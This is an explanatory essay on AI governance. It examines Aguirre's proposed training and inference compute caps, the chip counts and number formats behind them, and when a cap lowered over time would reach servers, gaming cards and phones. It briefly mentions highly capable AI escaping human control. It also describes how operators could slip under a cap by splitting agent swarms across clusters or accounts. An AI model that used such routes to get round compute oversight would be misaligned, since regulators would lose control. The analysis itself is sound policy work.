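# When falling limits on AI inference reach ordinary servers, computers and phones

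## What is an inference cap, and why would it have to fall?

An inference cap is a legal limit on the computation per second that an AI system may use while it runs. It is one of a group of proposals to keep AI a tool by restricting the hardware it runs on. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same work out of less computation, so a fixed cap restrains AI less each year, and a government that wants to keep restraining the same abilities has to lower it. Meanwhile, ordinary computers get faster. If both trends last long enough, a limit written for warehouses full of AI chips ends up at the level of an office server, then a desktop computer, and perhaps a phone.

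Anthony Aguirre has set out one such scheme in some detail. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He published a first version in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) and expanded it in March 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. The limits are in its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, and the procedure for applying them is in its *Appendixes*.

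### Training, inference and the units

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. To train a model, developers run it on enormous quantities of text and other data, score its output, and repeatedly shift the weights a little in whichever direction improves the score. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, when a person types a question, the computer uses the weights to produce an answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. A developer trains a model once or in a few stages, but inference continues for as long as anybody uses it.

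Both activities consist of arithmetic. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, like a distance, and FLOP/s measures a rate, like a speed. The amounts are so large that they are written as powers of ten. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Aguirre cites, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip performs more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, and Aguirre notes that precision and chip design can change the count tenfold. He suggests 16-bit numbers as the standard. A law that sets a cap needs to specify how operations are counted, or the cap will have no definite meaning.

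Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machine if it is big enough. This is called local AI. The difference matters for any limit on use, because a regulator can order a company to slow down or close a service but cannot recall a file from everyone who has copied it. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules. He assumes that some users will remove safeguards from a widely available model if they can.

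### Keeping AI to the role of a tool

Aguirre bases his case for limits on three properties of an AI system. Autonomy is the ability to act without much human oversight, generality is the range of tasks the system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. He considers systems that lack at least one of these manageable, though sometimes only with great effort. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but narrow and not very capable. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. He thinks the danger lies in systems that have all three properties to a high degree, because they could act as rivals to people and escape their control. He calls the remaining systems Tool AI, meaning systems that extend what people can do and stay under their direction. A tool-only regime is a set of rules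 that permits these tools and forbids systems with high levels of all three properties.

Aguirre concedes that developers will find the line hard to keep, since pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others. Lawyers could also argue for years about whether a given system counts as autonomous. Computation is easier to measure, which is much of its appeal as a backstop. Under Aguirre's proposed tiers of regulation, a developer could in principle get a system with all three properties approved by supplying strong enough guarantees of safety and control. Only the top tier is prohibited outright, and a system falls into it by exceeding a set number of FLOP or FLOP/s.

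### The numbers in Aguirre's proposal

Most of the thresholds come in pairs, one for the total computation behind a model's output and one for how fast the model runs.

| Provision | Total computation | Speed while running | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | Developers report their totals to a regulator |
| Remote permission | no figure | 10^18 FLOP/s, in a cluster with fast links | Chips need regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing |
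| Safe harbour from strict liability | 10^26 FLOP or less | 10^19 FLOP/s or less | Ordinary fault-based liability applies |
| Cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition |

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was common in data centres when he wrote, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 of them. He also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which probably assumes lower than 16-bit precision. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the other cap, 10^27 FLOP, in ten million seconds, or a little under four months. The reporting thresholds have the same ratio. The table gives an upper limit for the safe harbour, because Aguirre says only that it should be at least ten times below the caps. If the caps fell, the safe harbour would presumably have to fall too.

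The training cap covers more than training. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total includes the computation used to prepare its data, to fine-tune it later, and to train any larger model that supplied it with examples. A company therefore could not escape the cap by training a small model on the output of one that exceeds it. The 10^27 FLOP limit also includes the computation the model does to produce an output, counted from the last time a human significantly changed the input. Under these rules, a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then ran at the full permitted speed without human intervention would use up the rest of its allowance in about two months.

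In Aguirre's example of how to introduce these measures, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it requires registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires chip makers to build remote permission controls into their chips. The United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency can lower the cap "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc." It can also raise the cap if developers can offer very strong guarantees of safety. Aguirre gives no timetable or formula for either change, and describes the caps only as "adjustable as appropriate".

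As of October 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted an inference cap. Aguirre points to a US precedent, a 2023 executive order that required developers to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order set no ceiling, and the government has since rescinded it. The European Union's AI Act, as he describes it, sorts systems by risk and bans some, but does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

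### What a limit on speed adds to a limit on training

A training cap limits what one model can learn, but not how much computation its owner uses to run it afterwards. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, an owner with enough chips can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, or fewer copies that each work much faster than a person, and the copies can share what they learn. Inference has mattered even more since late 2024 because reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when their operators use more computation on those steps.

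Aguirre estimates, "very, very roughly", that a GPT-4-class model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed, which he takes to be about seven tokens a second. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would then allow one system to run 10,000 to 100,000 copies at that speed, or 100 copies that each work 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person.

The cap could admit many more copies, because Aguirre's estimate of the computation each one needs looks too high. It rests partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4. A model needs about two FLOP per token for each weight it uses, one for multiplication and one for addition, so the leaked figure would imply some 280 trillion weights. Aguirre describes models of this kind as having up to trillions. By the two-FLOP rule, Llama 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights that he treats as comparable to GPT-4, needs about 6 × 10^12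 FLOP/s at human speed, and the cap would admit more than 17 million copies. A regulator who counted chips' rated speed would admit many fewer, because real chips do far less arithmetic than their rating suggests. Aguirre's figure for the Llama model, which he takes from an Nvidia brochure, gives about 330,000 copies. With a range this wide, 10^20 FLOP/s does not correspond to a known quantity of AI labour.

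The same cap looks much tighter for a reasoning model. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with the person, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the entire cap. OpenAI has long since replaced o3, and the cap might have to fall because newer models may well solve the same puzzles with much less computation.

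Speed also matters to the tool-only idea. Aguirre argues that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that operates dramatically faster than they do, so he wants the most general and powerful parts of a system to run at roughly human pace, while narrow components may run as fast as any other program. His 2024 inference cap suited this purpose well because it was set at 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of his range for human-speed text, alongside a training cap of 10^26 FLOP. By March 2025 he had raised the inference cap ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP/s, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which he says need hundreds or thousands of times more computing speed to match human performance. But a cap that allows a reasoning model to run at human speed also allows a plain text model to run at 10,000 times human speed or more. At its starting level, the cap therefore works mainly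 as a barrier to very large systems and does little by itself to keep people involved.

The cap applies to a system, meaning a set of connected models and other software. It therefore limits how many copies of a model can work together, but not how many exist in the world. Ten unconnected clusters would each have their own allowance. How to count a single cluster that serves thousands of unrelated customers is a harder question and depends on the exact definition of the rate.

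### Better algorithms push the cap down

The idea of a limit that falls over time predates Aguirre's proposal. In TIME magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training methods improved. Data Center Dynamics quoted the passage in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

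Researchers at the institute later drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which kept the focus on training. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The researchers judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but expected advances in development methods to weaken it.

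Largely the same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose a regulator is worried about an ability that requires just over 10^20 FLOP/s, so that a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s blocks it. If researchers cut the computation needed for the same quality of work by a factor of 2.5 each year, the figure Aguirre cites for image recognition, then after a year a system with that ability needs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and is legal. The cap has not changed, but its effective limit, the level of ability it permits in practice, has risen. To keep blocking the ability, the regulator would have to lower the cap by the same factor every year. After five years the cap would be about 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed at which reporting begins under Aguirre's scheme. Nobody knows whether image recognition is a good guide to the most capable systems, and Aguirre does not claim that it is. He says that if the rate did hold for them,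 "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long."

A regulator might want a lower cap even if algorithms did not improve. Aguirre calls a computation limit a somewhat blunt tool, because computation is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the limit is quite low, it probably would not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. His starting numbers are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. A regulator who wanted to rely more on the cap, and less on liability and licensing, to maintain a tool-only regime would have to set the starting cap closer to what everyday hardware can do.

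### Faster chips bring everyday machines up

Faster hardware narrows the gap between the cap and ordinary computers by making the computers faster. It lets more people reach a given speed, and for less money, but it gives no reason in itself to lower the cap, because a faster chip doesn't change what a system can do with 10^20 FLOP/s. Better algorithms do change that, without affecting who owns fast machines. Discussions of a falling cap often conflate the two, although a government could respond to them quite differently. For instance, it could choose not to lower the cap as algorithms improve, but it could not easily stop computers from getting faster.

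In the 2024 essay, Aguirre estimated when hardware progress alone would bring a consumer graphics card up to his cap, which was then 10^16 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a top-end consumer card at the time, runs at about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or one-thirtieth of that cap. He cited a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year, and concluded that if this continued, a top-end consumer card could reach the cap "in a decade or so". The arithmetic is right, since a cost falling by 30% a year takes between nine and ten years to fall thirtyfold. But the calculation assumed a fixed cap. The 2025 cap is about 300,000 times the speed of the RTX 4090, so consumer cards would take much longer to reach it if it were never lowered.

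When the cap falls while chips get faster, the two effects multiply. If a regulator halves the cap in a year when chip speed doubles, the ratio of the cap to chip speed falls to a quarter of what it was. A gap of several hundred thousand times can therefore close faster than it would from either trend alone.

### What Aguirre concedes, and the choice that follows

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists both trends among the drawbacks of his own plan. As hardware gets faster, he writes, the system would "catch" smaller and smaller clusters "or even individual GPUs", the chips used in gaming computers as well as data centres. He expects AI and consumer chips to overlap significantly if costs keep falling, and says the hardware needed for a powerful system could become "uncomfortably small". Better algorithms might in time require a lower limit. They might also make the amount of computation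 largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate systems by their risks or abilities instead. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade.

His answer is that the caps would still buy time and give more control over how AI develops. This seems a fair reply to someone who objects only that the caps cannot last, since he never says they will. It is less satisfying about how they end. Much of his case for the plan's practicality depends on conditions that a falling cap would gradually remove. He calls the plan minimally invasive because it would cover only a few large companies and fairly significant clusters. He also expects most buyers of computer hardware to notice little, because consumer machines are so much slower than the ones that run advanced AI. This is plainly right when the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s, but it becomes less true with each reduction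 and is false once the cap reaches machines that people own.

Responsibility also shifts when people run models on their own computers. Aguirre's strictest liability rules would apply to those who create, provide or host a model, but not to end users. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer is both a host and an end user.

Once the cap had fallen to this level, a government could keep lowering it and extend the registration, monitoring and remote permission requirements to workstations, home computers and eventually phones. Or it could stop lowering the cap at an exemption floor, a speed below which it doesn't regulate machines. Everyday computers would then stay free of the rules, but every later improvement in algorithms would increase what they can do, so the limit on AI would be looser than the one the cap was meant to hold.

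## How soon would a falling cap reach servers, workstations and phones?

How long a government has before it faces that choice depends on four things: where the cap starts, how fast the machine runs today, how quickly such machines improve, and how quickly researchers cut the computation needed for a given task. With plausible values, a cap that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches a top gaming card in roughly 4.5 to 8.5 years and a phone in roughly 6 to 11. Most of the spread comes from how quickly researchers cut computation, which nobody has measured well.

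### The calculation

Let C0 be the starting cap and D0 the speed of a machine today, both in FLOP/s. Let g be the efficiency gain, the yearly factor by which the FLOP needed for a task shrink at fixed quality. If the regulator divides the cap by g each year to offset this, it stands at C0 / g^t after t years. If machines of that class get faster by a factor h each year, a new one then runs at D0 × h^t. The two are equal when

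t = ln(C0 / D0) / (ln g + ln h)

The numerator is the size of the gap, and the denominator is the speed at which it closes from both sides. Because the gap enters as a logarithm, even a large error in a machine's assumed speed changes the result fairly little. With g = 3 and h = 1.3, if a machine is ten times faster than assumed, the cap reaches it 1.7 years sooner, however large the gap was.

The simplest case is a fixed target (h = 1). The cap falls to Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s in 4.2 years if it shrinks threefold each year (g = 3), and in 2.0 years if it shrinks tenfold each year (g = 10). If the threshold had not changed by then, every system fast enough to require a report would be illegal.

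A gaming card runs at 10^15 FLOP/s today, and the cap starts 100,000 times higher. If new cards get 1.3 times faster each year, the cap would reach them in 8.5 years with g = 3 and in 4.5 years with g = 10. New cards would then run at about 9 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s respectively, so the cap would reach them before it fell to 10^15.

All this assumes a regulator who knows g and lowers the cap smoothly to match. A real agency would probably lower it late and in steps. Everyday machines would then stay legal for longer, and AI systems could do more in the meantime than the cap was meant to allow.

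### Number formats and the speed of a machine

A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes, so makers of AI chips usually give separate ratings for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, but that is often precise enough to run a trained model.

Sparsity complicates the ratings further. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the developer has arranged the zeros in a regular pattern. For these chips, makers quote a higher "sparse" speed that counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The "dense" speed leaves them out.

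NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.96 × 10^15 in 8-bit, with an asterisk on both figures. *H100*, from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, explains that the asterisk means the figures assume sparsity, and that they halve without it. The dense 16-bit speed is therefore about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so a thousand H100s total just under 10^18 FLOP/s.

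So Aguirre is counting dense 16-bit operations when he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s. His other equivalent, about 100 of the newer B200 chips, does not fit that count. Lenovo Press gives the B200 a 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s without sparsity, and Lockwood, whose website catalogues data-centre chips, gives 2.5 × 10^15 for a higher-powered version. At those speeds, reaching 10^18 takes 400 to 450 chips. A hundred are enough only in dense 4-bit arithmetic, or in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, which runs at the same speed. By the 16-bit standard that Aguirre suggests, a regulator who used his figure of 100 B200s would set the threshold about four times too low.

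The same ambiguity determines whether one current server rack, a cabinet of connected chips, already exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s. NVIDIA rates its newest, the 72-chip Vera Rubin NVL72, at 3.6 × 10^18 in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, 2.52 × 10^18 in dense 4-bit and 1.26 × 10^18 in dense 8-bit, all above the line. In dense 16-bit arithmetic the rack is rated at 2.9 × 10^17, so it would take four to exceed 10^18. The previous model, the GB300 rack, was also above the line in 4-bit arithmetic, rated at 1.44 × 10^18 sparse and 1.08 × 10^18 dense. The GB200 rack before that was above it only with sparsity, with a dense rating of 7.2 × 10^17.

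The amount of hardware that fits under the starting cap of 10^20 FLOP/s depends just as much on the arithmetic used. The cap equals about 350 Vera Rubin racks in 16-bit arithmetic and 28 in sparse 4-bit. NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would run at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just over the cap, and at almost fourteen times the cap in sparse 4-bit.

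A standard could weight each operation by the length of its numbers, so that a 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That would narrow the difference, but the Vera Rubin rack would still rate about twice as fast in dense 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The standard would also need to cover operations on whole numbers, which strictly speaking are not FLOP, because the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast on whole numbers as on decimals.

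| Machine | 16-bit speed, dense (FLOP/s) | Speed in short formats (FLOP/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 2.9 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^18 (4-bit, sparse) | Maker's ratings |
| Desktop AI workstation (DGX Station) | about 2.5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 (4-bit, sparse) | Maker's rating; 16-bit derived |
| Small desktop AI computer (DGX Spark) | about 1.3 × 10^14 | 10^15 (4-bit, sparse) | Maker's rating; 16-bit derived |
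| Top gaming card | 3.3 × 10^14 (RTX 4090) | 10^15 | Aguirre's 2024 figure; short format assumed |
| Laptop | no figure | 10^14 | Assumed |
| Phone | no figure | 3 × 10^13 | Assumed |

NVIDIA advertises the DGX Station at up to 20 petaFLOPS, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, without naming a format. Supermicro's *Super AI Station* (2026), the data sheet of a desktop built around the same chip, lists the same speed for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. The figure must include sparsity, because it is exactly 1/72 of the sparse rating of the 72-chip GB300 rack. NVIDIA says its figure for the much smaller, 1.2-kilogram DGX Spark is theoretical and uses sparsity. The table's 16-bit speeds for both desktops assume that the dense 16-bit speed is an eighth of the sparse 4-bit speed, as on the B200.

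The last three speeds in short formats are round numbers chosen for the calculation, not makers' ratings. The gaming card's speed is about three times the RTX 4090's 16-bit speed and equal to the Spark's 4-bit rating. The laptop's is about a third of the RTX 4090's speed, and the phone's is about a tenth. A gaming laptop's speed would be closer to the gaming card's.

### The dates

The next table assumes a cap that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s and machines that improve 1.3-fold a year.

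| Machine and speed today (FLOP/s) | Years until the cap reaches it, g = 3 | Years until the cap reaches it, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack, 3.6 × 10^18 (sparse 4-bit) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Server rack, 2.9 × 10^17 (dense 16-bit) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Desktop AI workstation, 2 × 10^16 (sparse 4-bit) | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Top gaming card, 10^15 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Laptop, 10^14 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Phone, 3 × 10^13 | 11.0 | 5.9 |

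If the cap took effect in October 2026, it would reach the gaming card in 2035 and the phone in 2037 with g = 3. With g = 10, it would reach them in 2031 and 2032. Although the phone is about thirty times slower than the gaming card in this table, the cap would reach it about two and a half years later with g = 3, and sixteen months later with g = 10. A government that waited until the rules covered gaming cards before considering phones would have only that long to do so.

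For the rack, the choice of number format moves the date by almost two years with g = 3. Whether the law counts a machine's rated speed or the work it does can matter even more. In an appendix, Aguirre defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. He notes that for a model running steadily, this is approximately the total speed of the cluster, but on a machine with one user it can be far below the machine's total speed.

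To write each token, the DGX Spark, for example, has to read from memory every weight the model uses for that token. Its memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second, which is about 550 billion 4-bit weights at half a byte each. With two FLOP per weight, the Spark does about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly 1/900 of its rating. A cap on work actually done would reach the Spark in this use about five years later than a cap on rated speed if g = 3, and 2.7 years later if g = 10. The difference would be much smaller for a machine that reads long documents or serves many people at once, because such a machine does more arithmetic with each weight it fetches.

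Other choices bring the dates forward. Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s is already about 1.6 years old. To block today what that cap would have blocked then, a regulator would have to start at about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s with g = 3, or 2.5 × 10^18 with g = 10, which is the dense 4-bit speed of one Vera Rubin rack. If the reporting threshold stayed a hundred times below the cap as both fell, it would reach a desktop AI workstation in about three years with g = 3, or a year and a half with g = 10. If a government chose Aguirre's 2024 cap of 10^16 FLOP/s instead, the cap would immediately cover the DGX Station, which exceeds that speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

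### How fast does the computation needed for a task shrink?

Companies publish their prices but seldom the number of FLOP behind an answer, so the best recent estimates of g start from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies archived language model prices from April 2024 to late 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on standard tests, which gives the cost of running each test. It then estimates how this cost changed from year to year for models with the same score. Its main results cover only frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

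The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it does not rule out rising costs.

These figures overstate g because prices can also fall without any reduction in FLOP, as chips get cheaper and competition reduces companies' margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. For open-weight models, where competition among hosts leaves little room for a markup, they found that prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. After adjusting for hardware costs, which they estimated fall 30% a year, they got about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, with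 confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8. These estimates are the main reason to use g = 3.

Even 3 may be somewhat high as an estimate of the FLOP saved. On its page for a server with eight B200 chips, NVIDIA claims that GPT-OSS-120B was about 4.5 times cheaper to run on B200-generation systems in April 2026 than on H100-generation systems with different software. It also claims a fivefold improvement on the newer systems since their launch from better software alone. The model's weights did not change, so it needed about the same number of operations per token throughout. A correction of 30% a year for cheaper hardware would not remove price falls this large. But if a cap counts rated speed, software that keeps the chips busier lets a permitted machine do more, and the regulator would have to lower the cap to offset that as well.

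Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a separate study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that is the total for two years, the yearly gain is about 1.8-fold, which would support a lower g.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. When the researchers included every open-weight model, not only those at the frontier, the gain after correcting for hardware was 1.9-fold a year on the mathematics test, and there was no gain on the science test. They suspect that many developers were aiming for something other than a high score at low cost, such as quick responses. The frontier looks like the better guide for setting a cap, since the regulator has to worry about the most efficient system that somebody could run.

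Estimates for training are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in the computation needed to train a model of given ability. The figure of 60 should not go straight into the formula, because the computation needed for training can fall much faster than the computation needed to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation used to train it, which would convert the range of 3 to 60 into about 1.7 to 7.7 for inference. This conversion is rough, since developers can also train a smaller model for longer to reduce the computation needed for inference.

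On this evidence, 3 is a reasonable central value for g and 10 is a fast case. Ten is above both confidence intervals for open-weight models and close to the uncorrected fall in price on the mathematics test.

The bigger difficulty is that g varies. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their scores on the science test, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Dividing by the same hardware correction leaves about 22 and 1.2. If a regulator divides the cap by 3 every year, it becomes about seven times looser each year for an ability whose computing needs shrink 22-fold, but 2.5 times tighter for one whose needs shrink 1.2-fold. After five years, the cap on the slower-changing ability is about a hundred times tighter than intended. A regulator could set the rate by the most dangerous ability, but would first have to know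 which ability that is and how quickly its computing needs are shrinking.

### What moves the date for a phone

Under the same assumptions, a cap starting at 10^20 FLOP/s and a phone running at 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s today would meet after the following number of years:

| Efficiency gain | Phones do not improve (h = 1) | 1.3-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.2 | 82 | 34 | 17 |
| g = 3 | 14 | 11 | 8.4 |
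| g = 10 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| g = 22 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The phone's rate of improvement matters a great deal when g is low but very little when g is high. The value of 1.3 is a guess based on performance per dollar, not on the speed of the chip in a typical device. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have improved somewhat faster. Between the H100 and the Rubin chip, which reached customers about four years apart, dense 16-bit speed rose fourfold, or about 1.4-fold a year. The highest advertised speed rose almost thirteenfold, or about 1.9-fold a year, but much of that came from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. Phones may well improve more slowly because they have small batteries and little cooling.

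The distant dates also assume that efficiency keeps improving throughout the period. With g = 3, the cap would reach a phone in eleven years only if researchers cut the computation needed for the same work by a factor of about 180,000. That value of g comes from price data covering about a year and a half. The fastest rates look especially unlikely to last, because a new ability may be expensive at first and then fall quickly in price once developers learn to reproduce it in smaller models. If efficiency stopped improving, the regulator would have no reason to keep lowering the cap, and only faster hardware would close the remaining gap.

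### Harder tasks use more computation

The computation needed for any given task is falling, but developers have been using more of it on difficult tasks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what follows if AI progress comes increasingly from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from training bigger ones. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, cites earlier work suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times more training. He points out that a user can choose where to use the extra inference, for example a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple, intuitive task, whereas a bigger model needs more computation for every task.

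The costs that Gundlach and colleagues collected are consistent with this. The cost of reaching a given score fell steeply, but the cost of testing each period's new models stayed level or rose, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. For some models, one run of the software test cost thousands of dollars.

A cap may therefore restrict hard tasks but not easy ones. If a hard task takes a thousand times more computation than an easy one, a cap that lets the easy task finish in one second at best makes the hard one take about 17 minutes. The cap would have to fall another thousandfold before the easy task also took 17 minutes. If the easy task still needs the same amount of computation, that fall takes 6.3 years at g = 3 and 3 years at g = 10.

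If a feared ability first appears in systems that need enormous amounts of inference, a cap far above the speed of everyday machines would already slow it down a lot, which could give a regulator some time. Ord notes that if each copy of a model needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. But the results by score suggest that the computation needed for the most advanced abilities also shrinks fastest. At a 22-fold gain each year, a need for a thousand times more inference would disappear in a little over two years.

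A limit on speed also doesn't stop people from running a slow machine for longer. In an earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord observes that many methods for using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computation no longer helps, so a user gains little from running a slow machine past that point. But developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. He cites OpenAI's demonstration of o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Higher plateaus make long runs on permitted machines more useful, so a regulator who wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to lower the cap faster than efficiency gains alone require.

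## Would a falling cap restrict ordinary commercial AI services?

Whether a falling cap would restrict ordinary commercial AI services depends mostly on what counts as one system. If a regulator adds together all the chips behind a service, the cap would restrict popular chatbots fairly early. The service that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran in early 2025 would reach its limit once the cap had fallen from 10^20 to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the regulator counts each conversation separately, the same service could keep running and growing under a cap thousands of times lower. Aguirre's proposal provides a basis for both ways of counting.

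### How Aguirre defines the rate

In Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of a single output, such as one answer from a chatbot, as all the computations that could have changed it. The graph contains the arithmetic the model did to write the answer, any computation that went into the question, and everything that counts towards the training cap. It extends back through the output of other AI models and ends wherever a person has made a significant change to the input.

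A computation belongs to the graph if it happened earlier and could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think the output doesn't depend on it.

The FLOP in the graph add up to the Output Compute, which the 10^27 FLOP limit applies to. The inference cap limits the Inference Compute Rate, which is how fast this total grows from one output to the next. Training computation is in the total before and after each output, so it cancels out. A small model's rate therefore reflects only its own size, even if it learned from a huge one.

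Suppose a model uses 10^11 FLOP per token and writes 20 tokens a second in a conversation. Serving that conversation then takes 20 × 10^11, or 2 × 10^12, FLOP/s.

Aguirre's shortcut takes the speed of the whole cluster as the rate of a steadily running model. This works if the cluster is producing one series of outputs. If it is producing thousands of unrelated answers at once, the shortcut gives a very different result from the definition, and Aguirre doesn't discuss that case.

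### Ten thousand users and ten thousand agents

Suppose a serving cluster answers 10,000 unrelated people at 20 tokens a second each. A regulator who treats all the cluster's output as one series would measure 200,000 tokens a second and a rate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If the regulator followed each causal chain instead, they would count 10,000 separate conversations at 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s each.

Now suppose the same cluster runs 10,000 agents, copies of the model that work on one large programming project and pass their results to each other. The rate for the cluster is the same as before. But the finished program depends on the work of all the agents, so the rate for the causal chain is now also about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If the operator moves the agents to ten separate clusters, the rate for each cluster drops to a tenth, but the rate for the causal chain stays the same.

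| Use of the hardware | Counted by cluster (FLOP/s) | Counted by causal chain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated users, one cluster | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^12 for each conversation |
| 10,000 agents on one task, one cluster | 2 × 10^16 | About 2 × 10^16 |
| The same agents on ten clusters | 2 × 10^15 for each cluster | About 2 × 10^16 |

If a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s applied to the total computation in each cluster, it would ban the chatbot service but allow the agents once their operator spread them across clusters. If it applied to each causal chain of computation instead, the chatbot service would be allowed and the agents would be banned wherever they ran.

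That makes the causal count look clearly better, but it is much harder to apply. Counting by cluster requires knowing only which chips are connected and how fast they are. Aguirre says that oversight of this kind could be limited to telemetry, with no direct access to data or models. The causal count depends on which outputs fed into which others, so it probably requires records of what agents and customers send each other. Even good records could miss a user who opens 10,000 accounts, gives each a piece of the task and combines the answers at home, because the conversations would look unrelated to the provider.

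Shared equipment is also a problem, because doubtful cases count toward the cap. A provider would have to show that one customer's conversation could not have affected another's. It could probably show this, since the model computes each answer from that customer's text alone. But providers also store intermediate results and reuse them when the same text comes up again, and some of those results may come from other customers.

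The cut-off at human input is also vague. If a manager's click on "approve" counts as a significant change, a company can break a long chain of agents into short ones with very little effort. If only substantial rewriting counts, a chain could run through many people's work and link conversations that nobody would call one system.

Read literally, the definition can also give rates that no machine involved ever reached. The 10,000 agents do 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP in one hour. If another agent then reads their combined results and writes its first token a second later, all of that computation is added to its total in one second. Its rate is then 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just under the starting cap. If the 10,000 agents had worked for two hours, the rate would exceed the cap. A workable law would have to average the rate over a fixed period, and the length of that period would matter a lot.

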